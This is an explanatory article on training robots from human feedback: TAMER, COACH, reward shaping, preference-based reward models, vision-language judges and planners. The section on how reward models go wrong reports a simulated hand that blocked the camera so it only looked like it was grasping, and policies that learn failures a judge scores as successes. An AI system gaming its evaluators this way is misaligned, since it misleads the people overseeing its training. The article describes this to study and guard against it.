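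Human feedback helped TAMER learn quickly in both of its first tests, but did not give it the best final performance. Nine people trained Tetris programs, which cleared about 66 lines on average in their third game. The best of the four other learning methods that Knox and Stone list had reached 5 lines by then, but two of the four cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In mountain car, agents trained by 19 people outperformed a conventional algorithm for the first five attempts before it caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

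TAMER also requires a lot of work from the trainer, because its predictions encode what to do in each situation but not the goal of the task. If someone puts a chair in the way of the cup, a robot that had learned the goal could look for another route, but a TAMER robot needs new scores for the steps around the chair. In their 2014 study, Knox and Stone acknowledge that ignoring future scores forces trainers to micromanage.

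### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Potential-based shaping, the fix for loops in hand-written rewards, works on these loops too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it and proved that it cannot change which policy is best. The bonus at each step is the discounted change in φ(s), the state's potential:

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

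The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses are:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁). The same happens with every later state, so after T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

The total is −φ(s₀) if the task ends in a state with potential 0, or if it continues forever with a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials. This total depends only on the robot's starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy remains the best.

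In the cup example, a natural potential is minus the distance to the cup: −2 at the start, −1 one step away and 0 at the cup. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the last step earns 0 + 1 = 1, and a step back costs 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The totals are then equal:

finishing: 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2

looping: (1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ÷ 0.19 = 2

Even a small environment reward for reaching the cup is now enough to make finishing the better choice.

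A trainer's raw scores don't have this form. If the trainer gives +1 for each step forward, the last step sets the potential one step from the cup at −1, and the first step sets the potential at the start at −1.9. The score for stepping back would then have to be 0.9 × (−1.9) + 1 = −0.71. The trainer gave −0.5, and that small difference is enough to make the loop worthwhile for the robot. People don't score robots that precisely, especially if they prefer praising to punishing.

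People's scores also reflect things that a potential cannot. A trainer may praise a gentle grip and scold a rough one even if both leave the cup in the robot's hand, but the bonus depends only on the states before and after the action. The potential must also stay fixed, while trainers change their standards. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of fixed bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

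The guarantee doesn't mean the robot will learn quickly. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on Ng and colleagues' paper, Klassen (2016) says an ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, but someone who knew that function would hardly need to train the robot. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner that gets no bonus but takes its initial Q-values from the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a better first guess, which later experience can correct. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) observes that most successful robot learning nevertheless used simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

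### Treating feedback as a comparison with usual behaviour

COACH, or "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", treats a score as an estimate of the advantage: how much better or worse the action was than what the robot would usually do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use it to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

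Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate, f is the trainer's score, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the robot getting more feedback on actions it takes more often. COACH uses the trainer's score where an ordinary actor-critic method uses the temporal-difference error, so it doesn't need a critic that learns to calculate that error.

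If the trainer's scores equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. The same holds if the trainer adds the same bonus, say 0.5, to the score of every action in a given state, because the bonus cancels out on average. Such a bonus doesn't mislead TAMER either, since the action with the highest prediction stays the same. It does the most harm to algorithms that add up the scores over time.

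If a trainer scores each action by its advantage, the scores change as the robot improves. Say dragging a half-full cup across the table is worth 1, carrying it tilted is worth 2, and carrying it level is worth 3. For a robot that always drags the cup, carrying it tilted has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. For a robot that always carries it level, carrying it tilted has an advantage of −1, and carrying it level has an advantage of 0, so the trainer can stop praising a skill the robot has already mastered.

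MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people score like this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, each person saw the dog either walk through the green squares, take a detour around them or take the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People scored each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

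| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average score for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

The same step could therefore earn praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before. This is a problem for TAMER, which learns a single score for each action in each state. But the results only partly support COACH. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no worse than usual, so its advantage is 0, yet people punished it about as much as a dog whose behaviour had got worse. People seem to have compared the dog with the ideal as well as with its past behaviour.

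MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds from camera images the trainer couldn't see. The trainer used a games controller to give +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each score to the movement made six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also applied the score, with less weight, to movements before that. For +1 and −1, the weight halved about every half second further back, but for +4 it halved only about every four minutes, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of movements at once.

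The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one, the trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole trip with +4. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of the study's authors and knew how COACH interprets scores, so it is unclear whether other people would do as well.

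With TAMER, praise can make a robot stop doing what it was praised for. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid button presses that added up to a high score, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer praised it once. TAMER had treated the single press as a low score for staying still, which lowered the predicted score for that action below the one for driving forward. With COACH, any positive score makes the praised action more likely.

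In 2009, Knox and Stone had already suggested that trainers expect more as a program improves, and recommended models that can adjust to new scores. Such models work if the trainer becomes stricter about every action at a similar rate, because TAMER only needs to rank the actions correctly. They don't help when the trainer starts praising one mastered action less, because a model that gives more weight to recent scores would unlearn that action even faster.

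### Using a score to say what to do next

People also use rewards to tell a robot what to do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants used a mouse to give scores between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a score was about it. The instructions described the scores as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the reward could only mean "use this next".

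This habit harms every method described so far. Systems that add up rewards give credit to Sophie's previous action, and so do TAMER and COACH, which look back a fraction of a second to find the action that earned the score. If Sophie has just put the flour in the wrong place, a reward for the bowl teaches her to put the flour there again.

Thomaz and colleagues propose separating the two messages. In their next version of the game, the left mouse button gives feedback and the right one directs Sophie's attention to an object, which she then tries to use. Najar and Chetouani describe this kind of method as influencing the robot's decision without changing its rewards or values. The drawback is that the trainer has to remember to use an extra control.

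Sophie's trainers also gave mostly positive scores, 69.8% on average. Most praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Punishment may also have seemed pointless because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. Thomaz and colleagues planned to have her undo her last action whenever she was punished, and to give people a separate way to encourage her.

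Trainers don't always give less feedback as a robot improves. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which feedback tapered off, and say this may be because people stop praising what the learner has mastered or because they get tired. But Sophie's trainers gave more scores per action over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues say people were encouraged when they realised that their feedback was working, which took a while because Sophie seldom improved within a single attempt. How often trainers give feedback is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot is doing.

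### Combining the two kinds of reward

Human reward gives a robot a fast start, and environment reward can correct the trainer's mistakes later. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to use both in mountain car, where the environment reward is −1 for every step before the car reaches the top. They combined SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, with each of two TAMER models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. The table compares the environment reward the combinations collected over 500 attempts with what SARSA(λ) collected alone.

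| How the program uses the predicted human score | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the Q-values only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best |
| Lets TAMER choose the action, less and less often | Second best |
| Adds it to the environment reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Adds it to the Q-values permanently, for choosing and learning | Better |
| Uses it to set the initial Q-values | Slightly better, but not consistently |
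| Turns it into a potential | Least effect |
| Offers "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| Adds it to the features the program learns from | Worse |

The best-performing method lets the trainer influence what the program tries, but updates the Q-values using only the environment reward. The weight on the human score shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so about 13% remains after 100 attempts. If the trainer's advice was poor, its influence fades away, and the program keeps what it learned from trying it.

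Adding the score to the reward also worked, although it failed in the cup example. One reason is that mountain car's environment reward penalises loops. If every step towards or away from the cup also subtracted 1 from the reward, finishing would earn 1.9 − 1.9 = 0, while looping for ever would earn 2.9 − 10 = −7.1. A penalty for wasted time and a fading weight on the human score both make simple addition less risky.

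The potential-based version keeps its guarantee but loses most of the trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest score that TAMER predicted for any action there. In the cup example, the potential would be +1 both at the start and one step from the cup, so the bonus would not favour going forward over going back between them. This happens because the trainer's scores compare actions within a state and reveal little about which states are better.

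The combinations worked best when the initial Q-values were low. High initial values normally encourage exploration, because every action the program tries turns out worse than expected, which makes untried actions look better. But they also make the trainer's recommended actions look worse as soon as the program tries them. All these results come from one simulated task and two trainers' models, and Knox and Stone chose the best setting for each method, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

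### When feedback is late, missing or wrong

DQN-TAMER applies the winning idea to neural networks. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, train two separate networks. One learns Q(s, a), the return to expect from the environment reward. The other learns H(s, a), the score to expect from the person. The robot picks the action with the highest value of:

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

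Both weights start at 1. The human weight α_h then shrinks by 0.01% per step, to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.007 after 50,000. If α_h is 0, the system is an ordinary deep Q-network, a neural version of Q-learning; if α_q is 0 instead, it is Deep TAMER, which learns only from the person.

Arakawa and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated maze, where a program acted as the trainer. It gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the tests with delay, 30% of the scores arrived on time, 60% arrived one step late and 10% two steps late. DQN-TAMER was not given these figures and treated all three delays as equally likely.

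Adding the scores to the environment reward helped the deep Q-network learn when the scores arrived immediately, but when they were delayed, it did no better than using no human feedback. This is because a late score can be credited to the wrong action. In the cup example, if the robot steps forward and back while each score arrives one step late, it is praised for stepping back and punished for stepping forward. DQN-TAMER did better with delayed scores because it spreads each score over the last few actions, as TAMER does, and keeps human scores out of its estimate of the environment reward.

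When the simulated trainer gave feedback less often, every method learned more slowly, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. In another test, the trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment reward. DQN-TAMER also did best when feedback stopped in a second simulated task, in which a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination.

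These results are good evidence for keeping the two value functions separate when feedback is late or missing. However, the simulated trainer judged every step by the same rule, without becoming stricter as the agent improved or rewarding actions in advance. The tests therefore don't show whether DQN-TAMER can handle these habits, which MacGlashan and Thomaz found in real people. Its human network predicts one score per action, like TAMER's, so fading praise could mislead it in the same way until the human weight has shrunk.

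In one demonstration, Arakawa and colleagues used a real person's facial expressions to train a small robot car to get through a physical maze. A camera system counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. If such errors are random, an action that always pleases the person still earns an average reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7, so the car can still learn, but more slowly. The car learned the maze, but they report no run without the facial feedback, so it isn't clear how much the feedback helped.

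## Can a learned model stand in for the person who judges?

A trainer can score every movement for a few minutes, but hard skills take far more practice. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips over about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the person judging it worked for less than an hour. The rest of the scores came from a reward model, a neural network that learns from a sample of human judgements to predict how a person would score anything the robot does. The predictor in TAMER is a simple reward model. TAMER maximises only the next predicted score, whereas the backflipping robot maximised the sum of its predicted scores over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

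### Turning comparisons into scores

The method behind the backflips comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair, without giving either a score. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

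The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each clip has a total reward R, the sum of the rewards for its steps, and that the person usually but not always picks the clip with the higher total:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) ÷ [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(R_B − R_A)]

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Suppose the reward model gives a total of 3 to a clip of the robot carrying a cup level and 2 to a clip of it carrying the cup tilted. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the level cup is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If a clip of the robot dragging the cup gets a total of 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the level cup to the dragged one is 88%.

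To train the network, the program adjusts it to reduce a loss, added up over all the comparisons so far:

loss = −ln P(the clip that the person chose)

The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the level cup and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the tilted one. Each answer pushes the chosen clip's total up and the other clip's total down, in proportion to the probability that the model gave the other clip. The more surprising answer, the tilted cup, therefore changes the model almost three times as much as the expected one (0.73 against 0.27).

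This means a careless click can produce a large loss. If the totals differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from a single answer at about 3.

Comparisons can also rule out the loops that praise creates. If a person rates pacing back and forth in front of the cup the same as standing still, the rewards for each have to add up to the same total. But comparisons can't fix the overall level of the rewards. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves every prediction the same, yet it would give a robot a reason to put off finishing a task that ends at the cup. Christiano and colleagues gave all attempts at their robot tasks the same length, which makes the overall level harmless, though their main reason was to keep an early ending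 from revealing anything about the goal.

### How many comparisons it takes

Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to the performance of training on the benchmark's own reward. On a four-legged walking task, the contractors' answers worked better than answers generated from that reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stands upright.

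*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gets more out of each answer by using an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer. The reward model keeps changing as answers come in, so the stored rewards go out of date. PEBBLE recalculates all of them after every update of the model.

PEBBLE also delays the first question, because an untrained robot mostly twitches and nobody can say which of two such clips is better. The robot first spends 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show behaviour worth comparing.

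| Method | Task | Who compared | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | Mostly contractors | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| | Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each | Mixed; never passed the first level of one game |
| | Repeated backflips | The researchers | 900 | Learned |
| PEBBLE | Three walking and running tasks | A program | 1,400 each | Equal to training on the true reward |
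| | Backflip | The researchers | 50 | Learned |
| | Waving a front leg | The researchers | 200 | Learned |

The two backflips came from different sets of simulated tasks, so the drop from 900 to 50 doesn't measure the improvement exactly. In every row where the researchers compared the clips themselves, they knew how the algorithm worked.

PEBBLE also corrected a hand-written reward. A simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score on the benchmark while walking on one leg. When 200 human comparisons replaced the benchmark's reward, the walker learned to walk on both legs.

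### How a reward model goes wrong

In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and people judged it from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. People preferred those clips, and the reward model correctly predicted that they would. The error came from what the judges could see, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have strengthened the model's prediction that this behavior was good.

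The robot learned to block the camera's view without any aim to deceive. Reinforcement learning tries many movements and keeps those with high scores, and a robot is more likely to block the view by chance than to find a firm grasp. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between hand and object. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Neither remedy would help people judge contact forces, which no camera shows.

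A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Nobody could have rejected this behaviour earlier because the early clips had contained nothing like it. The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the robot's behaviour changes.

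Designers can also limit how far the policy may drift from behaviour that people have seen. A common way is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r̂(a) ÷ β)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy blocks the camera once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores this trick 2 points above everything else. With β = 1, the robot uses the trick about seven times as often as the reference policy, but still in only 0.7% of attempts. Without the penalty, it would use the trick every time. The penalty also limits rare but good movements just as much, so it suits robots that are already fairly competent.

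### Comparing along several scales

The Bradley-Terry model rates all behaviour on one scale, but people often judge by several criteria. Suppose one robot puts toast on a plate with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. A person asked which is better overall may answer inconsistently across such pairs, which adds noise to the reward model's training data.

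Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, have people compare two full videos along several axes, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating. A single reward model takes a video and the name of an axis as input and outputs a score for that axis. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to each axis separately.

The policy, a vision-language-action model, then learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into its instruction. An unhygienic attempt might carry the label "hygiene: −2.1". To get good behaviour, the operator writes high scores into the instruction. The program expresses scores in standard deviations from the average recorded attempt, which makes it easier to ask for a score within the range of those attempts. This limits drift too, though less strictly than a penalty.

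Torne and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot arm, with 20 attempts per method and task. They collected 239 to 325 pairs of videos per task. The second column below shows results from the same policy training with a single overall preference. It used about as many labels, except for the shorts.

| Task | Several axes | One overall preference | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts |
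|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The difference between 11 successes and 6 for the shorts could be chance, but the difference between 14 and 2 for the toast almost certainly isn't. People also gave each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because someone who has watched two videos can answer five questions about them.

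The experiment was only partly "freeform". People named their own axes for the toast task and came up with 41 different labels, but the researchers set the axes in advance for the other three. The results are therefore better evidence for using several axes than for letting people invent their own.

How the policy uses the scores also matters. In a simulated task of moving two objects into boxes, using scores on several axes gave 84% success and using one overall preference gave 79%, a difference within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues averaged the scores across axes into one number and used it to weight the examples for imitation, success fell to 18%.

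*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lets people add a reason to each choice they make when comparing options, such as "because it avoids collisions". The program encodes the reason and uses it in training.

### Corrections in words

"Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" contains information that would take many comparisons to convey. FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, uses such sentences to change what a robot pays attention to. As *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes, the robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the distance from the cup to the laptop. A language model reads the correction and edits the list of features in three steps:

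- add a missing feature (distance to the laptop);
- generalise it (distance to any electronic device);
- mask features that don't matter (distance to a wooden bowl).

The robot then sets the weights from demonstrations. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a demonstration shows a path round the laptop but not whether the person cared about the laptop, the table edge or the bowl.

In seven simulated grid tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the worst. A method that could only add features did as well on tasks that only required adding them, but fell to 0.59 on others. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list of features at once gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99, with no clear pattern.

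Twelve people then typed corrections for simulated robot arms, giving five in a row to each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performance, understanding their intent and avoiding side effects. Compared with a method that could only mask features, FLEX was rated significantly higher only on understanding intent. The researchers also combined the typed corrections with demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, but nobody corrected a physical robot while it was moving.

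The researchers also fixed the goal for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the path to aim for, so the participants weren't expressing their own wishes. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to generalise, which fails for personal or unusual preferences. It can infer that someone who worries about a laptop probably worries about a phone, but not that a particular owner comes back for half-full cups. It also ignores degree. Telling it to "stay even further away" doesn't change the weights, because the instruction names no new feature.

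*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, goes further and has language models write the reward itself as program code. The models first work out what a remark means in context, so that "Actually red" becomes an instruction to put the red cube at the bottom instead of the purple one. They then break the task into stages and write code that rewards each stage. Reinforcement learning trains several policies on different versions of the code, and the person picks a favourite.

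Srivastava and colleagues tested 116 preferences in five simulated settings. The preferences came in sequences of two to four, each building on or contradicting the last. The policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and people were satisfied with 86% of the results. Satisfaction is the better measure here because the generated code also defines what counts as success. When the researchers removed the step that interprets each preference, measured success was higher but satisfaction was lower, because the code often stayed almost the same and the robot kept succeeding at the old task.

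In simulation, the code can read the exact position of every object, but a physical robot has to estimate positions from its cameras. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that if the available variables leave out something important, the code can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour. Language models can also add unwanted requirements. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model's reward for a walking task penalised going faster than one metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though the task treated neither as a mistake.

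### Language models as judges

All these methods still need a person to watch the robot. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, could watch instead. *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) tests models on five types of feedback in six simulated settings. It compares their answers with those of an expert program, not a person. The table gives results for three of the settings. The first three columns of figures are for DeepSeek R1, a text-only reasoning model, and the last is for the best of four vision-language models.

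| Feedback | Walking along a cliff on a grid | Household text game | Robot arm, described in words | Robot arm, shown in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two actions is better? | 100% | 83% | 56% | 82% |
| Is this action the best one? | 98% | 76% | 46% | 43% |
| What is the best action? | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| What is the best next state? | 100% | – | – | – |
| How should this action change? | – | – | 7% | 5% |

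The models did well where a few words describe the whole situation. They did badly with a robot arm, whose position and movements are lists of numbers, except when comparing two actions from an image. These models are old by late-2026 standards, but the ranking of the questions fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that people find comparisons easier than absolute judgements.

A robot's owner needs to know how often a model agrees with people about real attempts. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first found that models that judged progress more accurately also produced better policies in three simulated tasks (a correlation of 0.83). They then tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes with human-checked progress scores from 1 to 5, and none did well across all tasks. A model they trained to judge progress improved a physical robot more than a Google model did, but less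 than human rewards did.

*OSCAR* (2026) compares a vision-language model's labels with human labels on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. The labels matched on 78 clips. The model labelled 90% of the failures correctly, but only 66% of the successes.

People don't always agree with each other either. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently marked failures in each of 914 robot clips. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. The model in *OSCAR* works out at 0.56 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the clips and questions differed, but it suggests that the model is less reliable than a second person.

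In the broadest test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), 13 models judged 2,197 attempts collected from 14 sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but did little better than chance when it depended on contact, as in assembly. FailBench didn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may score above 77%. Still, GPT-6 Astra also misjudged contact in the case of the mug that only overlapped its peg.

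Several obvious remedies helped little. With longer reasoning, the models still tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. A majority vote of the best three models added about two percentage points at three times the cost. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome also added about two points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Special training helps on familiar robots, but the benefit often doesn't carry over. The larger of the two RoboReward judges scored 62% on FailBench, below most general models, although the pair had ranked first and fourth on their own benchmark. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 records of robot attempts. Its input is ten frames of the attempt and, where available, the final view from other cameras. On new attempts by a familiar type of robot arm, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%. On robots and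 laboratories that were not in its training data, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the same model without the special training.

A model that judges accurately on average can still give a bad reward signal, because reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior the model wrongly scores highly. If a robot were trained on the verdicts of the model in *OSCAR*, a real success would receive an average reward of 0.66. A failure that looks convincing from the camera could receive close to 1, so the robot would learn to produce that failure, much as the simulated hand learned to block the view.

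The owner can check whether the policy is exploiting errors in the learned model by also judging a sample of attempts. A hundred labels are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about eight percentage points. The owner should draw a new sample each time the policy changes and include plenty of attempts that the model marked as successes, since exploited errors would appear there.

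## How can human feedback be combined with a planner?

A person or a reward model can only score behaviour the robot has already tried, and a robot that acts at random will almost never clear a whole table. A planner can work out the full sequence of actions before the robot moves, if someone has described what each action requires and what it changes. People then only need to give feedback on what the description leaves out, such as whether someone has finished with their cup.

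Three systems from 2019 to 2022 use human feedback to change different parts of planning. PACMAN changes which actions the planner may include in a plan, APPLE changes the planner's settings, and BLIND changes the path a robot arm follows. The part that feedback changes determines which mistakes a person can correct and how much of the planner's safety remains.

### What a planner can guarantee

A symbolic planner works with statements such as "the cup is on the table" instead of images or joint angles. *PDDL-ART* (2026) describes the standard format, in which a domain lists the object types, their possible properties and the robot's actions, and a problem gives the starting situation and the goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, "carry the cup to the sink" might require that the cup is on the table and the gripper is empty, and its effect is that the cup is in the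 sink. The planner returns a valid plan if there is one and otherwise reports failure.

A valid plan is only as good as the description the planner works from. That description may be too permissive, for instance because it has no symbol for whether someone still wants a drink. It may also be too strict, for instance because it says the robot needs an empty gripper to close the dishwasher, when the robot could push the door shut with its elbow. Human approval and disapproval correct permissive descriptions much better than strict ones.

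### PACMAN: changing the available actions

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Joint Planning and Learning Framework for Human-Aided Decision-Making*, combine a symbolic planner with an actor-critic method. PACMAN starts with a random policy and repeats this loop:

1. For each state, draw one action from the policy. Only these actions are available at the plan's first time step.
2. Search for a plan that reaches the goal. If there is none, add another time step with newly drawn actions and search again, up to a set limit.
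3. Carry out the plan. After each action, compute the temporal-difference error δ and use it to update the critic.
4. If the person has given feedback f on that action, replace δ with f.
5. Update the policy with COACH's rule, using δ as the score and β as the learning rate.
6. Plan again with the new policy.

Like COACH, PACMAN treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. A companion paper, Lyu, Yang and colleagues' *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming*, presents this as a remedy for the loops that appear when a robot adds up praise. When the person gives no feedback, PACMAN learns from the environment reward instead. The feedback never reaches the critic, so a bad trainer can't corrupt the value estimates directly.

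Lyu and colleagues illustrate planning with three cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 1, has to reach cell 3 and can move left or right. The planner has to find a time step at which the policy drew "right" for cell 1, then a later one at which it drew "right" for cell 2. In their example, the policy draws actions for three time steps, and the two-move plan uses the first and third.

An untrained policy draws "right" half the time, so it makes the plan possible within two time steps in 25% of cases and needs four time steps on average. Suppose the person then answers "good" (+1) to both moves and β is 0.5. If each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its weight, the chance of drawing "right" rises from 50% to 62% in both cells, and the plan becomes possible within two time steps in 39% of cases. The feedback changes little when only one route leads to the goal. With several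 routes, the planner tends to find the one whose actions the policy favours, so approval can move the robot from one valid plan to another.

Lyu and colleagues tested PACMAN on two small simulated problems. In Four Rooms, an agent crosses a grid of 100 squares. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for entering a dangerous red square, and gains 5 for reaching the goal. In Taxi, a taxi on a grid of 25 squares picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a wrong pick-up or drop-off, and gains 20 for a correct drop-off.

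Both problems had a helpful trainer and a misleading one. The trainer either gave feedback every time, gave it half the time, had it reversed at random 30% of the time, or combined the last two faults. Lyu and colleagues compared PACMAN with three methods that had no planner:

| Method | Four Rooms | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER+RL, which combines predicted human scores with the environment reward | Slower to learn than PACMAN and more variable | More variable; slow to learn from a misleading trainer |
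| Reward shaping with Bayesian Q-learning | Same | Same |
| PACMAN's actor-critic method without the planner | Same | Same |

These results held for all four feedback schedules, including the one that was both infrequent and partly reversed. PACMAN still varied a lot at the start in Four Rooms, because the planner tried longer plans before settling on a short one. In Taxi, it varied a lot at the start only when feedback was both infrequent and partly reversed. Lyu and colleagues report the results as learning curves averaged over ten runs.

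Some of this robustness comes from averaging, as with the misread facial expressions. If 30% of a helpful trainer's scores are reversed, an action that deserves +1 still averages +0.4. If the trainer is misleading, the reversals help, because they turn bad advice into good advice.

The planner accounts for the rest. In Taxi, the misleading passenger gives the wrong location, which would lead the taxi to attempt a pick-up there. But the planner's description allows a pick-up only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place, so no valid plan includes the mistake. The description doesn't cover slow traffic, so the helpful passenger can still influence the route by suggesting a detour around it. However, the detour takes extra moves, so the environment reward discourages it whenever the passenger is silent.

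PACMAN's success in Four Rooms is harder to explain. The misleading trainer encourages the agent to enter the red squares. If the trainer comments on every move, the feedback always replaces δ, and the 10-point penalty never affects the policy. Lyu and colleagues attribute the success to plans that head for the goal, which give the agent less opportunity to wander into danger.

The comparison shows that the planner helped, but not how much the feedback helped, because every method with a planner also used human feedback. Also, the trainers were hypothetical users, not actual participants.

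PACMAN would also have a problem in the table-clearing task if the state didn't record whether the owner has finished. If the owner says "bad" when the robot takes a half-full cup, the policy becomes less likely to take a cup in that state, so the robot will also leave the cups it should have taken.

### APPLE: changing the planner's settings

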